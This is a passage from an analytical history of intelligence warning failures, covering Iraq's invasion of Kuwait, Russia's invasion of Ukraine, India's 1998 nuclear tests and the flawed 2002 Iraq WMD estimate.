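| 25 July | Enough troops to occupy all of Kuwait in five days | Iraq is putting pressure on Kuwait and is unlikely to use force |
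| 27 July | Supplies for the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, moving south | Tensions are subsiding, and Kuwait will probably give Saddam most of what he wants |
| 30 July | Forces still in place | Some military action is likely if Kuwait refuses |
| 1 August | Artillery in forward positions | An invasion is imminent |

The DIA's watch conditions indicated more concern than its written judgments did. It raised them on 21 July, 25 July and 1 August, when it and the Middle East command went to the highest level. No American command or agency had ever done that before a conflict began. When senators asked on 25 July about the signs of an invasion, a DIA analyst replied that they had already appeared.

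Walter "Pat" Lang, the DIA's senior officer for the Middle East, did not think Iraq was bluffing. On 19 July he told his director that the Iraqi activity was "not a rehearsal", and on 27 July he and his colleagues told Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq was going to invade. Three days before the invasion he wrote that Saddam had moved "a force disproportionate to the task at hand, if it is to bluff", according to Bob Woodward's *The Commanders*.

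Charles Allen, the national intelligence officer for warning, reached the same conclusion about a week before the invasion. He told Mitzel that the force was much larger than Iraq needed to seize Kuwait's part of the Rumaila field. Histories of the war usually report that he put the chance of some Iraqi military operation above 60 percent in his memorandum of 25 July. That figure covered both a small seizure of border territory and a full invasion, so officials could accept it and still expect only the smaller operation.

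General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regarded Lang's message as a personal opinion without new facts. By Woodward's account, Powell noted that the Iraqis still lacked the communications and munitions for an attack and had no aircraft in place to support one. These were the right things to look for, since an attacker needs them and a bluffer can do without them. But their absence was less reassuring than it would have been before an attack on Iran, because Kuwait was small and weakly defended. An army that expects to win in five days can attack without much of what it would need for a long war.

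### Why officials kept to the bluff theory

James Baker, the secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs, which Mitzel quotes, that on 31 July King Hussein of Jordan and President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt were still telling Washington not to worry. Many people in the region believed that one Arab state would not invade another. Israel's Mossad thought Saddam's threats were meant to deter an Israeli attack, and most American allies worried that the United States would overreact.

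Some of the apparent agreement among well-informed governments that Iraq's 1990 buildup was a bluff came from Saddam himself. He had told Mubarak in late July that he would not use force while talks with Kuwait continued. Other leaders trusted Mubarak's account, so officials in Washington could easily hear the same promise several times and mistake it for independent evidence.

April Glaspie, the American ambassador in Baghdad, heard a similar promise when Saddam summoned her on 25 July. According to the Iraqi transcript, she told him that the United States had no opinion on disputes between Arab states, such as his border disagreement with Kuwait. Her answer gave him no new reason to stop, but critics go too far when they accuse her of giving him permission to invade. His divisions had been moving for about a week, and she was repeating her government's policy.

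Saddam's side of the conversation is more useful for judging the warning. He promised to do nothing before meeting the Kuwaitis, but he also told Glaspie not to push Iraq into war or leave war as its only way to protect its dignity. Together, these remarks suggested that he would attack if the talks failed. Officials took comfort from the promise, and Kuwait partly stood down its troops the next day. The talks collapsed on 1 August, and about 100,000 Iraqi troops invaded that night.

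Baker explained that "no realistic calculation of [Saddam's] interests" could have foreseen a full invasion. This is mirror-imaging, since the decision to invade depended on how Saddam himself saw his interests.

Saddam would have made the same speeches if he had only wanted to frighten Kuwait into paying, so they can't have shown by 17 July that an invasion was nearly certain, as Mitzel thinks. Bick and Potter (2026) argue more carefully in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* that analysts too often dismiss leaders' public statements, but that these are a much better guide to long-term aims than to timing or methods. Saddam's speeches were good evidence that he would not drop the dispute, which should have worried anyone who expected Kuwait to resist his demands.

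CIA's *Strategic Warning* lists Kuwait with Pearl Harbor among the major failures to warn effectively. Lang and Allen did warn officials, but their own agencies' reports gave those officials reasonable grounds to disagree. Even officials who thought a bluff was more likely had reason to do more than send a few tanker aircraft to the Emirates for an exercise, which was the main US response.

### Iraq's second move south

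In early October 1994 Saddam sent Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait again, while pressing the United Nations to lift its sanctions. This time President Clinton responded within days, sending an aircraft carrier, warplanes and ground troops, some of whom could use tanks the US Army had already stored in Kuwait. Iraq announced on 10 October that it would withdraw, and five days later the Security Council told it to pull the units back and keep them out of the south.

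Saddam may have given up a real plan to invade, or he may only have wanted attention for his complaint about sanctions. Under either explanation, he would have withdrawn when American forces arrived, so the withdrawal can't show which is true. To settle the question, historians would need evidence of what he had decided before the Americans reacted.

The same doubt applies to 1961, when Iraq claimed Kuwait, Britain sent troops there, and no invasion followed. Mitzel, however, treats Britain's response as a correct reading of the threat.

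The 1994 deployment was still sensible. The invasion of 1990 had shown how damaging a missed warning could be, and the tanks stored in Kuwait made a response quicker and cheaper. Both made it worth sending troops at a lower probability of attack.

### What convinced Washington and London about Ukraine

After the Russian buildup of spring 2021, President Biden met President Putin in Geneva in June, partly to calm the situation, and the White House thought the crisis was over. By early November, 90,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine's border again, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022).

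American analysts could compare the new buildup with the one that spring. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study of how Washington shared its intelligence, describes the briefing Biden received in mid-October, which drew on intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images. Russian troops were stockpiling munitions and food. The Americans had also learned much of the plan, in which two forces would take Kyiv from the north within days while Russian military intelligence eliminated President Volodymyr Zelensky and installed a friendly government.

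Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, later mentioned another difference from the spring. Putin had sharply increased funding for military contingencies and reserve forces while Russia's pandemic response was short of money. Hot Air's *U.S. struggled to convince allies and Zelensky of risk of Ukraine invasion* (2022) quotes her from a Washington Post reconstruction. The increase was costly and hard for outsiders to see, so it would have been a poor way to frighten Ukraine.

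How the Americans learned of the plan is still mostly secret. Former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted anyone could eavesdrop on Putin himself, and thought it more likely that the plan became visible as he gave orders and more officials had to know about it. Bick and Potter note that specific intelligence of this kind led the agencies to expect an invasion. Putin's long essay of July 2021, which claimed that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, had alarmed analysts without persuading them.

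British intelligence agreed with the Americans. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that British officials were struck by the units and large ammunition stocks left behind after Russia's September exercise, and by the arrival of the support troops an invasion would need.

American officials knew the plan but not whether Putin would use it. William Burns, the CIA director, went to Moscow in early November and came away believing that Putin had decided to attack, according to Jones. But in December Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said publicly that Putin had not yet decided, and Biden did not say he was "convinced" that Putin had decided until less than a week before the invasion. Much of Jones's account rests on interviews that American officials gave after they knew they had been right, so they may remember being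 more certain than they were.

### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted it

When Haines briefed NATO's ambassadors in mid-November, French and German officials replied that Russia did not have enough troops near Ukraine to occupy it. Lang had also reasoned from the size of the force in 1990, but he concluded that the Iraqi force was too big for a bluff. Both arguments depended on how large a force the leader thought he needed. Putin expected little resistance, so he may have thought his force was big enough.

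Other allies thought the buildup was an exercise or a means of pressure, or feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack. Some also doubted American intelligence because of Iraq, and the Americans would not show them all the evidence for fear of exposing its sources. *Only Brits and Balts were onboard* (2022), a summary of the Washington Post's account published by the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, reports that only Britain and the Baltic states heeded the warnings. Jones adds that Canada's ambassador also accepted Haines's evidence.

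Events in the spring of 2021 gave people reason to doubt that Russia would invade. Putin had gathered an army, obtained a meeting with the American president and sent most of the troops home, as he might have done after a successful bluff. In November Ukraine's defence ministry described the new movements as more of the same political pressure. But Haines later said that Putin had clearly been considering some military action even in the spring, so the earlier buildup may have been more than a bluff.

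French military intelligence saw the buildup clearly but disagreed about its purpose. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence, explained afterwards that his services thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Russia did suffer heavy losses, which American officials privately put at about 300,000 casualties, including 120,000 dead, by August 2023. Gustafson and colleagues call the French reasoning mirror-imaging, because the French assumed that Putin expected the same losses and would be deterred by them. The French did not accept that an attack was coming until the evening before it began.

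Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was ready to attack but had not decided to. This was close to the White House's public position. But according to later reports, he told Burns shortly before the invasion that it would not happen, and he was in Ukraine for talks when it began.

Zelensky's position is harder to judge, because he had reasons to sound calm whatever he believed. Officials in Kyiv put the economic damage from the war scare at more than $15 billion, and he feared panic would make people flee before an attack. He also worried that full mobilization would let Putin claim Ukraine was the aggressor. When the Americans warned him, he asked why they had not sent better weapons sooner if the danger was so urgent. Still, an intelligence adviser close to him said Zelensky believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

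Ukrainian military intelligence was more worried. Its chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said in November 2021 that Russia would attack in January or February, and that the Americans' estimate was almost the same. But many Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the east and thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. On 12 January Burns told Zelensky that the Russians meant to seize Hostomel airport, near the capital. The Russians still achieved tactical surprise there on 24 February, and outnumbered the defenders in the north twelve to one.

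After a month of briefings, the doubters in NATO still thought Russia was unlikely to invade Ukraine, but they agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right. Planning made sense even if an invasion was unlikely, because it took little effort and being unprepared would have done serious harm.

### Publishing the intelligence

Biden also decided to release some of the intelligence to the public. He wanted to deter Putin, unite the allies and make it harder for Russia to invent an excuse for war. The intelligence agencies checked each item first to protect their sources.

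On 3 December 2021 the Washington Post published leaked American estimates that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January American officials accused Russia of preparing to stage an attack on its own side, named four Ukrainian officials who they said were working for Moscow, and reported that blood supplies were moving towards the border. On 3 February they described a plan for a fake video of Ukrainian atrocities, with corpses and actors playing mourners. Journalists and researchers could check the claims about troops against commercial satellite images, but not the claims about secret plots.

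None of this stopped the invasion. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that governments should never treat such releases as a way to deter an attack. It is harder to say whether the releases spoiled Russia's excuses. If Russia dropped the fake video because the Americans had described it, the warning worked, but an observer would also see no video if Russia had never been serious about the plan.

The effect on the allies is clearer, though modest. The releases did not persuade Paris or Berlin, but Haines and Burns both credited American intelligence with helping to unite governments behind Ukraine. The invasion would have produced some of that unity anyway, but the intelligence also gave the allies time they would not otherwise have had to prepare sanctions and send weapons. British officials who wanted to give Ukraine anti-tank missiles used it to make their case.

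Publishing intelligence also had drawbacks. Each item gave Russia a hint about where it was being watched. The warnings frightened investors in Ukraine, which helped Putin if he was bluffing. The Americans also expected attacks on dates that passed without one, including 20 January and 16 February. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from a British defence institute, notes that critics were already comparing the warnings to the boy who cried wolf. The invasion saved the agencies' reputation. If Putin had accepted concessions and withdrawn his troops, the same releases would probably have looked like a repeat of the 2003 intelligence failure on Iraq, even if he had been ready to attack.

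### The wrong estimate of the two armies

The governments that read Putin's intentions correctly were badly wrong about how the war would go. American officials thought Kyiv could fall easily, and they reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. One American forecast put Russian military deaths at 3,000 to 10,000.

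Analysts had counted Russia's tanks and aircraft accurately but found training, leadership and morale much harder to measure. Russian forces brought supplies for only about four days of fighting and failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences. General Scott Berrier, the head of the DIA, later admitted he had been wrong to doubt the Ukrainians' will to fight. Gustafson and colleagues suspect that some analysts were overcorrecting for Afghanistan, where the American-backed government had collapsed in August 2021.

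Underestimating Ukraine's army may have made the correct warning easier to believe. Putin also expected a quick victory, so an analyst who shared his low opinion of that army could see why an invasion would appeal to him. The French had a better idea of how damaging the war would be for Russia, which led them to predict wrongly that he would not invade. Analysts needed to know Putin's estimate of the two armies to predict whether he would attack, but governments needed an accurate estimate to decide what help to send Ukraine. Some critics argue that a better estimate would have brought more weapons sooner.

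## How India hid test preparations it knew were watched in 1998

In December 1995 the American ambassador showed a senior Indian official a satellite photograph of India's nuclear test site, which let India see how the United States was watching it. No test followed that winter. But on 11 and 13 May 1998 India announced five underground tests at the same site, and American intelligence had given no warning of them.

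### The protest of 1995

India's nuclear test site is at Pokhran, in the country's north-western desert. India tested its first nuclear device there in May 1974, called the explosion peaceful, and then held no more tests for 24 years. Late in 1995 American satellites photographed new activity at the site. Declassified documents edited by Burr (2013) show how hard the pictures were to read. One message described the evidence as "clear as mud", and analysts puzzled over cables at the site that seemed to change shape, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from a different angle.

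The photograph was clear enough for the State Department to order an urgent protest on 10 December. Within days, Ambassador Frank Wisner showed it to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire. The New York Times broke the story on 15 December, although the State Department had wanted to keep it quiet. President Clinton telephoned Rao, and India's foreign minister denied that any test was planned.

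India learned from the 1995 episode which signs had given it away. The episode also made Washington more confident that satellites would detect any preparations and that India would back down under pressure. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) draws on 1999 interviews in which some American officials attributed their confidence before the 1998 tests partly to the success of 1995.

That confidence in satellites was already misplaced. In May 1996 the Hindu nationalist BJP held power for less than two weeks, and its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told the scientists to go ahead with a test. American intelligence noticed more activity at Pokhran, but Fair reports that it missed the most important step, the placing of at least one nuclear explosive in a shaft. Vajpayee withdrew the order because he might lose a vote of confidence, as he then did, and leave his successor to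 face the consequences.

### What India changed

*Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) gives the fullest list of India's precautions in 1998, but its sources vary in quality. The best check on them is a press conference on 2 June 1998 by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who had reviewed the failure for the CIA's director, George Tenet. His report is still secret, but the CIA (1998) published a transcript of the press conference.

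| What India reportedly did | Basis for the claim | How well it stands up |
|---|---|---|
| Told very few people about the decision | Jeremiah's review | Well |
| Worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its parking place by dawn | A New York Times report two weeks after the tests | Fairly well, since moving vehicles had helped give India away in 1995 |
| Hid shafts under netting, and cables under sand and plants | The same report | Fairly well, for a similar reason |
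| Sent scientists in small groups under false names, dressed as soldiers | No source given | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Gave the shafts code names such as "White House" | An Indian article of 2018 about a film of the story | Weakly |
| Faked preparations for a missile test on the other side of the country to draw satellites away | An Indian newspaper report four days after the first tests | Poorly, since Jeremiah gave the story little credence |

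India did not need a trick to turn American attention towards missiles. Several of the officials Fair interviewed said they had considered India's missile programme more pressing than nuclear tests, because India was already building and deploying missiles.

When a reporter asked Jeremiah whether India had practised deception, he said only that it had "an effective denial activity". The better-supported measures in the table were also denial, because they hid real signs of the preparations without supplying false explanations like those Germany gave Stalin.

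### What anyone could read

The BJP's interest in nuclear weapons was no secret. In its manifesto for the 1998 election, the party promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", which meant taking them into service. In August 1996, while out of office, Vajpayee had asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" According to Burr, the American embassy concluded that Vajpayee and his party favoured a test.

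Vajpayee became prime minister again on 19 March 1998 and won a vote of confidence on 28 March. Pakistan tested a new missile, the Ghauri, on 6 April, and two days later the Indian government decided to test nuclear weapons. On 13 April, five days after that decision, the CIA finished a paper on the new government's prospects. According to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006), the CIA paper barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that a change in nuclear policy was not imminent.

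The manifesto was weaker evidence than it looks now. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, points out that every major Indian party wanted to keep the nuclear option open, and that people considered Vajpayee a moderate within his party. The pledge did not mention a test. In 1996, a leading Indian nuclear scientist had encouraged American officials by saying that India's capability did not need testing.

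Pakistan's warnings were also hard to use. Its prime minister wrote to Clinton on 3 April that India was about to make its nuclear programme operational. When a reporter reminded Jeremiah that the Pakistanis had given explicit warning, he replied that they had been doing so "since about 1974". Pakistan had reason to accuse India whether or not a test was coming, so Washington could not learn much from one more accusation.

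Indian officials, meanwhile, were reassuring. Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, visited Delhi on 14 April. American officials told Fair that Vajpayee had described a long strategic review and said there was no need to worry. His home minister said the party knew the difference between campaign rhetoric and governing. In the State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1998) of 14 May, its spokesman counted 20 high-level contacts with India in recent weeks and months and accused India of "a campaign of duplicity". India replied in its embassy's *Comments on US Spokesman's statements* (1998) that it "never gave any assurances or guarantees" and had said it could give none.

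Both statements may be narrowly true, because an official can describe a review without promising to wait for it. Some of the Indians may also have been sincere. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former ambassador to India, told ABC's *This Week with Sam Donaldson and Cokie Roberts* (1998) that four people had made the decision and that those who promised a review had not known about it. This explanation cannot excuse Vajpayee, who knew about the decision.

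The assurances should have changed the estimate very little, whichever officials were sincere, because a government would have given them whether it had no plan to test or was hiding one. Clark goes further and advises analysts to start looking for the opposite whenever a government says what it will or won't do. This is a sensible reason to look but a poor basis for a prediction, since India had also denied planning a test in December 1995, and no test followed.

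### Mirror-imaging

Jeremiah's "bottom line" was that intelligence analysts and policymakers had assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave". They expected an Indian politician to treat his manifesto as an American would a party platform, and to drop the awkward promises once he saw how difficult governing was. They also could not see why India would give up the economic benefits of good relations with the United States.

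Mirror-imaging usually begins when analysts ask what they would do in another person's place, which is a reasonable question. They know some of the facts that person faces, such as the sanctions that would follow a test, but not how much the person cares about each one, so they substitute their own priorities. The answer then feels like common sense, and colleagues who share those priorities will agree with it, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. Jeremiah found that several other governments had not expected the tests either, and Best quotes an American scholar who wrote that spring that the BJP was unlikely to antagonize the United States "by going openly nuclear".

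According to Fair, American officials compared testing, which would bring sanctions, with not testing, which would bring trade, technology and a visit from Clinton. Many of India's nuclear scientists were instead comparing a test now with a test later, or with never being able to test again. They thought the 1974 explosion had not proved a reliable weapon, and they feared that the international treaty banning nuclear tests would close their last opportunity in September 1999, when its members were due to review it. The sanctions that Washington relied on to prevent a test also gave India a reason to test soon, because they would hurt more as its economy became more dependent on foreign trade.

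Fair thinks the Indians were wrong to believe the treaty gave them a September 1999 deadline. An analyst who correctly judged that it did not would have been less likely to predict the test. To predict it, he needed to know what the Indians believed, including their mistakes. A State Department official was still baffled in 1999, telling Fair, "we can't figure out why in the hell they would jeopardize all of this".

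American analysts who knew of India's earlier near-tests also had a good reason, independent of mirror-imaging, to doubt that it would test in 1998. Indian scientists had pressed for tests in 1982 or 1983, 1995, 1996 and 1997, and the politicians had refused or changed their minds every time. But counting these episodes leaves out why each one ended without a test. Vajpayee had stopped in 1996 because his government was about to fall, and that reason no longer applied after 28 March 1998.

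Some officials did expect a test eventually. One at the Defense Department recalled a warning from the American ambassador that India might test within about a year, and one at the State Department called the surprise "tactical, but not strategic", a view Fair shares. Both officials were speaking after the tests, however, and may have remembered their expectations as firmer than they were. The CIA paper of 13 April is better evidence of what the agency was telling the government at the time.

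### One analyst and too many pictures

Jeremiah said that one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. Speaking of American intelligence in general, not only its work on India, he also said that a great deal of what was collected ended up "on the cutting room floor" without anyone having seen it. Much of the available coverage was used to watch hostile states and to support American commanders with troops in the field, who sometimes received more than they needed.

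Diamond (1998), an Associated Press reporter, wrote that recent pictures of Pokhran had shown nothing unusual, so no India imagery analyst was on alert when the first clear signs of a test appeared late on Sunday night, the day before the first tests. An analyst on duty could have given a few hours' notice, which would have spared the CIA some embarrassment but left almost no time for diplomacy.

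Earlier signs were harder to pick out because Pokhran had been busy for years. Much of the activity analysts saw in 1995 and 1996 had begun in the early 1990s and continued until the tests. The scientists kept the site close to ready, so the final preparations added little to what satellite images normally showed. This conditioned analysts to see activity there as routine, whether or not India planned it.

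To find out what analysts could have seen, Jeremiah had ten of them, with three assistants, review the evidence for about five days. The analysts put in the equivalent of about ten working weeks for one person, and they knew that a test had taken place. Even so, Jeremiah said only that they could begin to piece together signs that "something might be going on". That result gives little support to the idea that one overworked analyst had missed something obvious.

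When asked how much of this was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he said "about equal". The Federation of American Scientists (1998), a research group that follows the intelligence agencies, put more of the blame on assessment, arguing that the BJP's victory should have led analysts to expect both a test and an effort to hide it. That criticism is fair even if no one could have found a clue in the photographs, because an analyst who expected concealment would have taken less comfort from pictures that showed nothing unusual.

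Jeremiah doubted that a warning would have stopped the tests, and many of the officials Fair interviewed agreed that Washington had too little to offer or threaten. A warning could still have helped Washington deal with Pakistan. Fair found that nobody in the American government had planned for an Indian test. The deputy secretary of state left for Pakistan on 13 May to argue for restraint, and Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May. With a warning, American diplomats would have had a month to prepare their case instead of two days, though Pakistan might have tested anyway.

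### The same faults in 1974

American intelligence had also missed India's first test, in 1974, and its staff wrote a post-mortem that July. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), the State Department's intelligence bureau had warned two years earlier that the low priority given to India meant an effort to hide preparations "may well succeed". An estimate in August 1972 then put the chance that India had decided to test at roughly even. In the post-mortem, staff argued that the odds should have been 60 to 40 in favour. Either figure was high enough to justify a close watch, but the agencies' reporting on the subject fell off over the 20 months before the test.

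The Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974) also found that analysts had requested satellite photographs but did not ask the interpreters to study them. Each group of analysts may have assumed that somebody else was responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions.

Richelson calls the reviews of 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar". In response to the 1974 review and several other post-mortems, the agencies had listed nine actions, including steps to make sure that photo interpreters studied requested photographs. But a 1976 review found that the 1974 recommendations had little effect, partly because the people who set priorities were unsure how much policymakers cared about the spread of nuclear weapons. India tested on only two occasions in 24 years, and between them an agency could neglect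 Pokhran without anyone noticing the consequences.

The main difference between 1974 and 1998 was India's knowledge of American methods. In 1974, the American agencies had not looked hard enough at the test site, and India had learned little about what they could see there. By 1998, the agencies had revealed to India what they could see.

### Spending an indicator

Jeremiah thought the disclosures by the ambassador and the press had probably hurt "a little bit", but he defended the decision to use the photograph. He argued that intelligence has no value if it stays in a building, and he believed American pressure had probably prevented tests in 1995 and 1996.

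The benefit is less certain than he suggested. In January 1996 a State Department analyst wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without authorizing a test, and Burr thinks that is what happened. If so, Washington revealed some of its best indicators to stop a test that Rao was not going to order. Wisner could not have known this in December 1995, and India could easily have dismissed a protest without evidence. The harm is also uncertain, because India already knew that satellites passed over Pokhran and might have improved its concealment anyway. Either way, analysts who did not allow for better concealment would be wrongly reassured by images that showed no preparations, like those in the earlier example who did not know that an army was hiding its field hospitals.

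Whether the disclosure is public makes little difference. Wisner showed the photograph in private, to the one government that could use it to hide a test. How hard the sign is to hide matters more. India could easily cover its cables with sand, but Russia could not have hidden 100,000 troops even after seeing pictures of them in the newspapers. A government that must reveal something therefore gives up less by revealing signs that are hard to hide. If it has to reveal one that is easy to hide, Jeremiah's advice was to start looking for other indicators at once.

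## Iraq's missing weapons and the opposite error

In 1998 American analysts saw nothing unusual in pictures of India's test site and did not suspect that India was hiding its preparations. When they could not find chemical or biological weapons in Iraq in 2002, they took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

The intelligence agencies wrote their estimate quickly. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, recounts that members of Congress asked for it in September 2002, during a debate about attacking Iraq. The agencies had never produced a national estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons, and they finished this one by 1 October.

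After the invasion, President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman. It told him that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. *Case Study*, the commission's chapter on Iraq, traces each main piece of evidence from the first report to the final mistake.

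### What the agencies claimed

The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The table compares its main claims with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion.

| Subject | What most agencies judged | Confidence | Who dissented | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
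|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and was likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | State Department; Energy Department on one point | No attempt to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants to make more | High that it had weapons | Nobody | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992; no evidence of mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons | High that it had weapons | Nobody | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
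| Drones | Iraq probably meant them to spread biological agents | Not given | Air Force | Iraq built them for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Some flew farther than the United Nations allowed, and Iraq had kept a few dozen Scuds | High that it had banned missiles | Nobody | Right about the range, wrong about the Scuds |

The agencies had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use such weapons, whether he would secretly attack American territory, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. These questions mattered at least as much to the case for war as the size of his stockpile.

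The State Department's intelligence bureau thought that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep the means of building them. But it thought the evidence was too weak to show a full programme, and refused to guess when Iraq might have a bomb. The Energy Department agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, but rejected the main evidence for this. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought Iraq's new drone was too small to have been designed mainly for spraying germs.

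The agencies also suspected that Iraq might send drones against the United States, because an Iraqi purchasing agent had tried to buy software with American maps. While the agencies were still agreeing on the text of their estimate, a CIA analyst found that the seller's website had offered the maps as an option with the autopilots the agent wanted, so the agent might have ordered them by mistake. Several analysts asked to soften the estimate's phrase "strongly suggests". Their request reached the CIA's director, George Tenet, only after the agency heads had met to approve the estimate, and he left the wording alone.

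Three days after the secret estimate, the CIA published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), for Congress and the public. The estimate had begun "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The paper began "Iraq has continued", which presented an inference as a fact.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought they were rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were casings for artillery rockets.

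The tubes had the same alloy and exact dimensions as those in the Nasser 81, a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy had published these details in August 2001. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's official authority on conventional weapons, said the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later told the WMD Commission that they had not known the Nasser's dimensions. CIA analysts took the center's opinion as expert support for their own.

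Every agency agreed that the tubes could be made to work in a centrifuge, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way. The agreement showed only that the centrifuge theory was possible, and the rocket theory fitted the tubes much better. They exactly matched those used in an existing rocket, which would have been a strange coincidence if Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. The tubes would also have made poor rotors. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to produce one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run.

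CIA officials passed up a chance to test their theory that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq had copied its Nasser rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and in September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency refused, saying it already knew what the tubes were for. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

The Energy Department's doubts also had less influence because the department accepted the majority's conclusion for other reasons, including Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The other agencies put little weight on the uranium reports. Readers of the estimate therefore saw near-unanimous agreement on the nuclear programme, even though the agencies did not accept each other's reasons.

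One of the CIA's arguments had some basis. Iraq had asked for more precise tubes than its rockets seemed to need, and just before the war it was accepting cruder, domestically made ones. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to fear. When their rockets kept missing, engineers had tightened the specifications to satisfy an impatient boss, without working out what was wrong.

### Curveball

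"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. That service would not let Americans question him, but it passed his statements to the Defense Department's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Largely because of these reports, American intelligence agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging that it did.

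There were early reasons to doubt Curveball. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, though his handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it still believed much of what he reported. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path he said the mobile plants used. Analysts speculated that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to fool the satellites.

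The agencies attributed their judgment on mobile plants to several sources, though all except one had supplied only a single report. In May 2002, the Defense Department issued a notice that one of these single-report sources was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and by July analysts were using it again.

Nobody took responsibility for checking Curveball's credibility. The Defense Department's officers considered themselves a "conduit" and left that to the analysts, who could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible. Similarly, the army and navy commanders in Hawaii in 1941 had each relied on the other's precautions. The estimate called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant that the machines he described could work, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

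In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that the man had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed there were other good sources. In December one of his officers argued heatedly with a weapons analyst about Curveball, and the analyst won. The chief later said he had also warned the CIA's deputy director, and had warned Tenet the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. The deputy director did not remember being warned, and Tenet denied that he had been. The WMD Commission could not fully settle whose account was right. It thought the criticism had become milder as it moved up the agency, and found no evidence that anyone had passed it to Powell.

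After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year the mobile programme supposedly began. He had claimed to be present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998, but he was abroad at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May.

### The uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign service sent the CIA three reports of a uranium sale by Niger to Iraq. One contained the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about the sale. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract, but said an Iraqi delegation had approached him in 1999 about expanding trade, which he took to mean uranium. Officials could therefore use Wilson's findings either to support the reports or to doubt them.

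This claim mattered less in the agencies' analysis than in the public argument for war. The agencies left it out of the estimate's key judgments, and the State Department's intelligence bureau called the African reports "highly dubious". Iraq already had about 500 metric tons of yellowcake (a refined form of natural uranium) and low-enriched uranium, which international inspectors checked once a year. Buying more would mainly have suggested that Iraq wanted uranium the inspectors did not know about.

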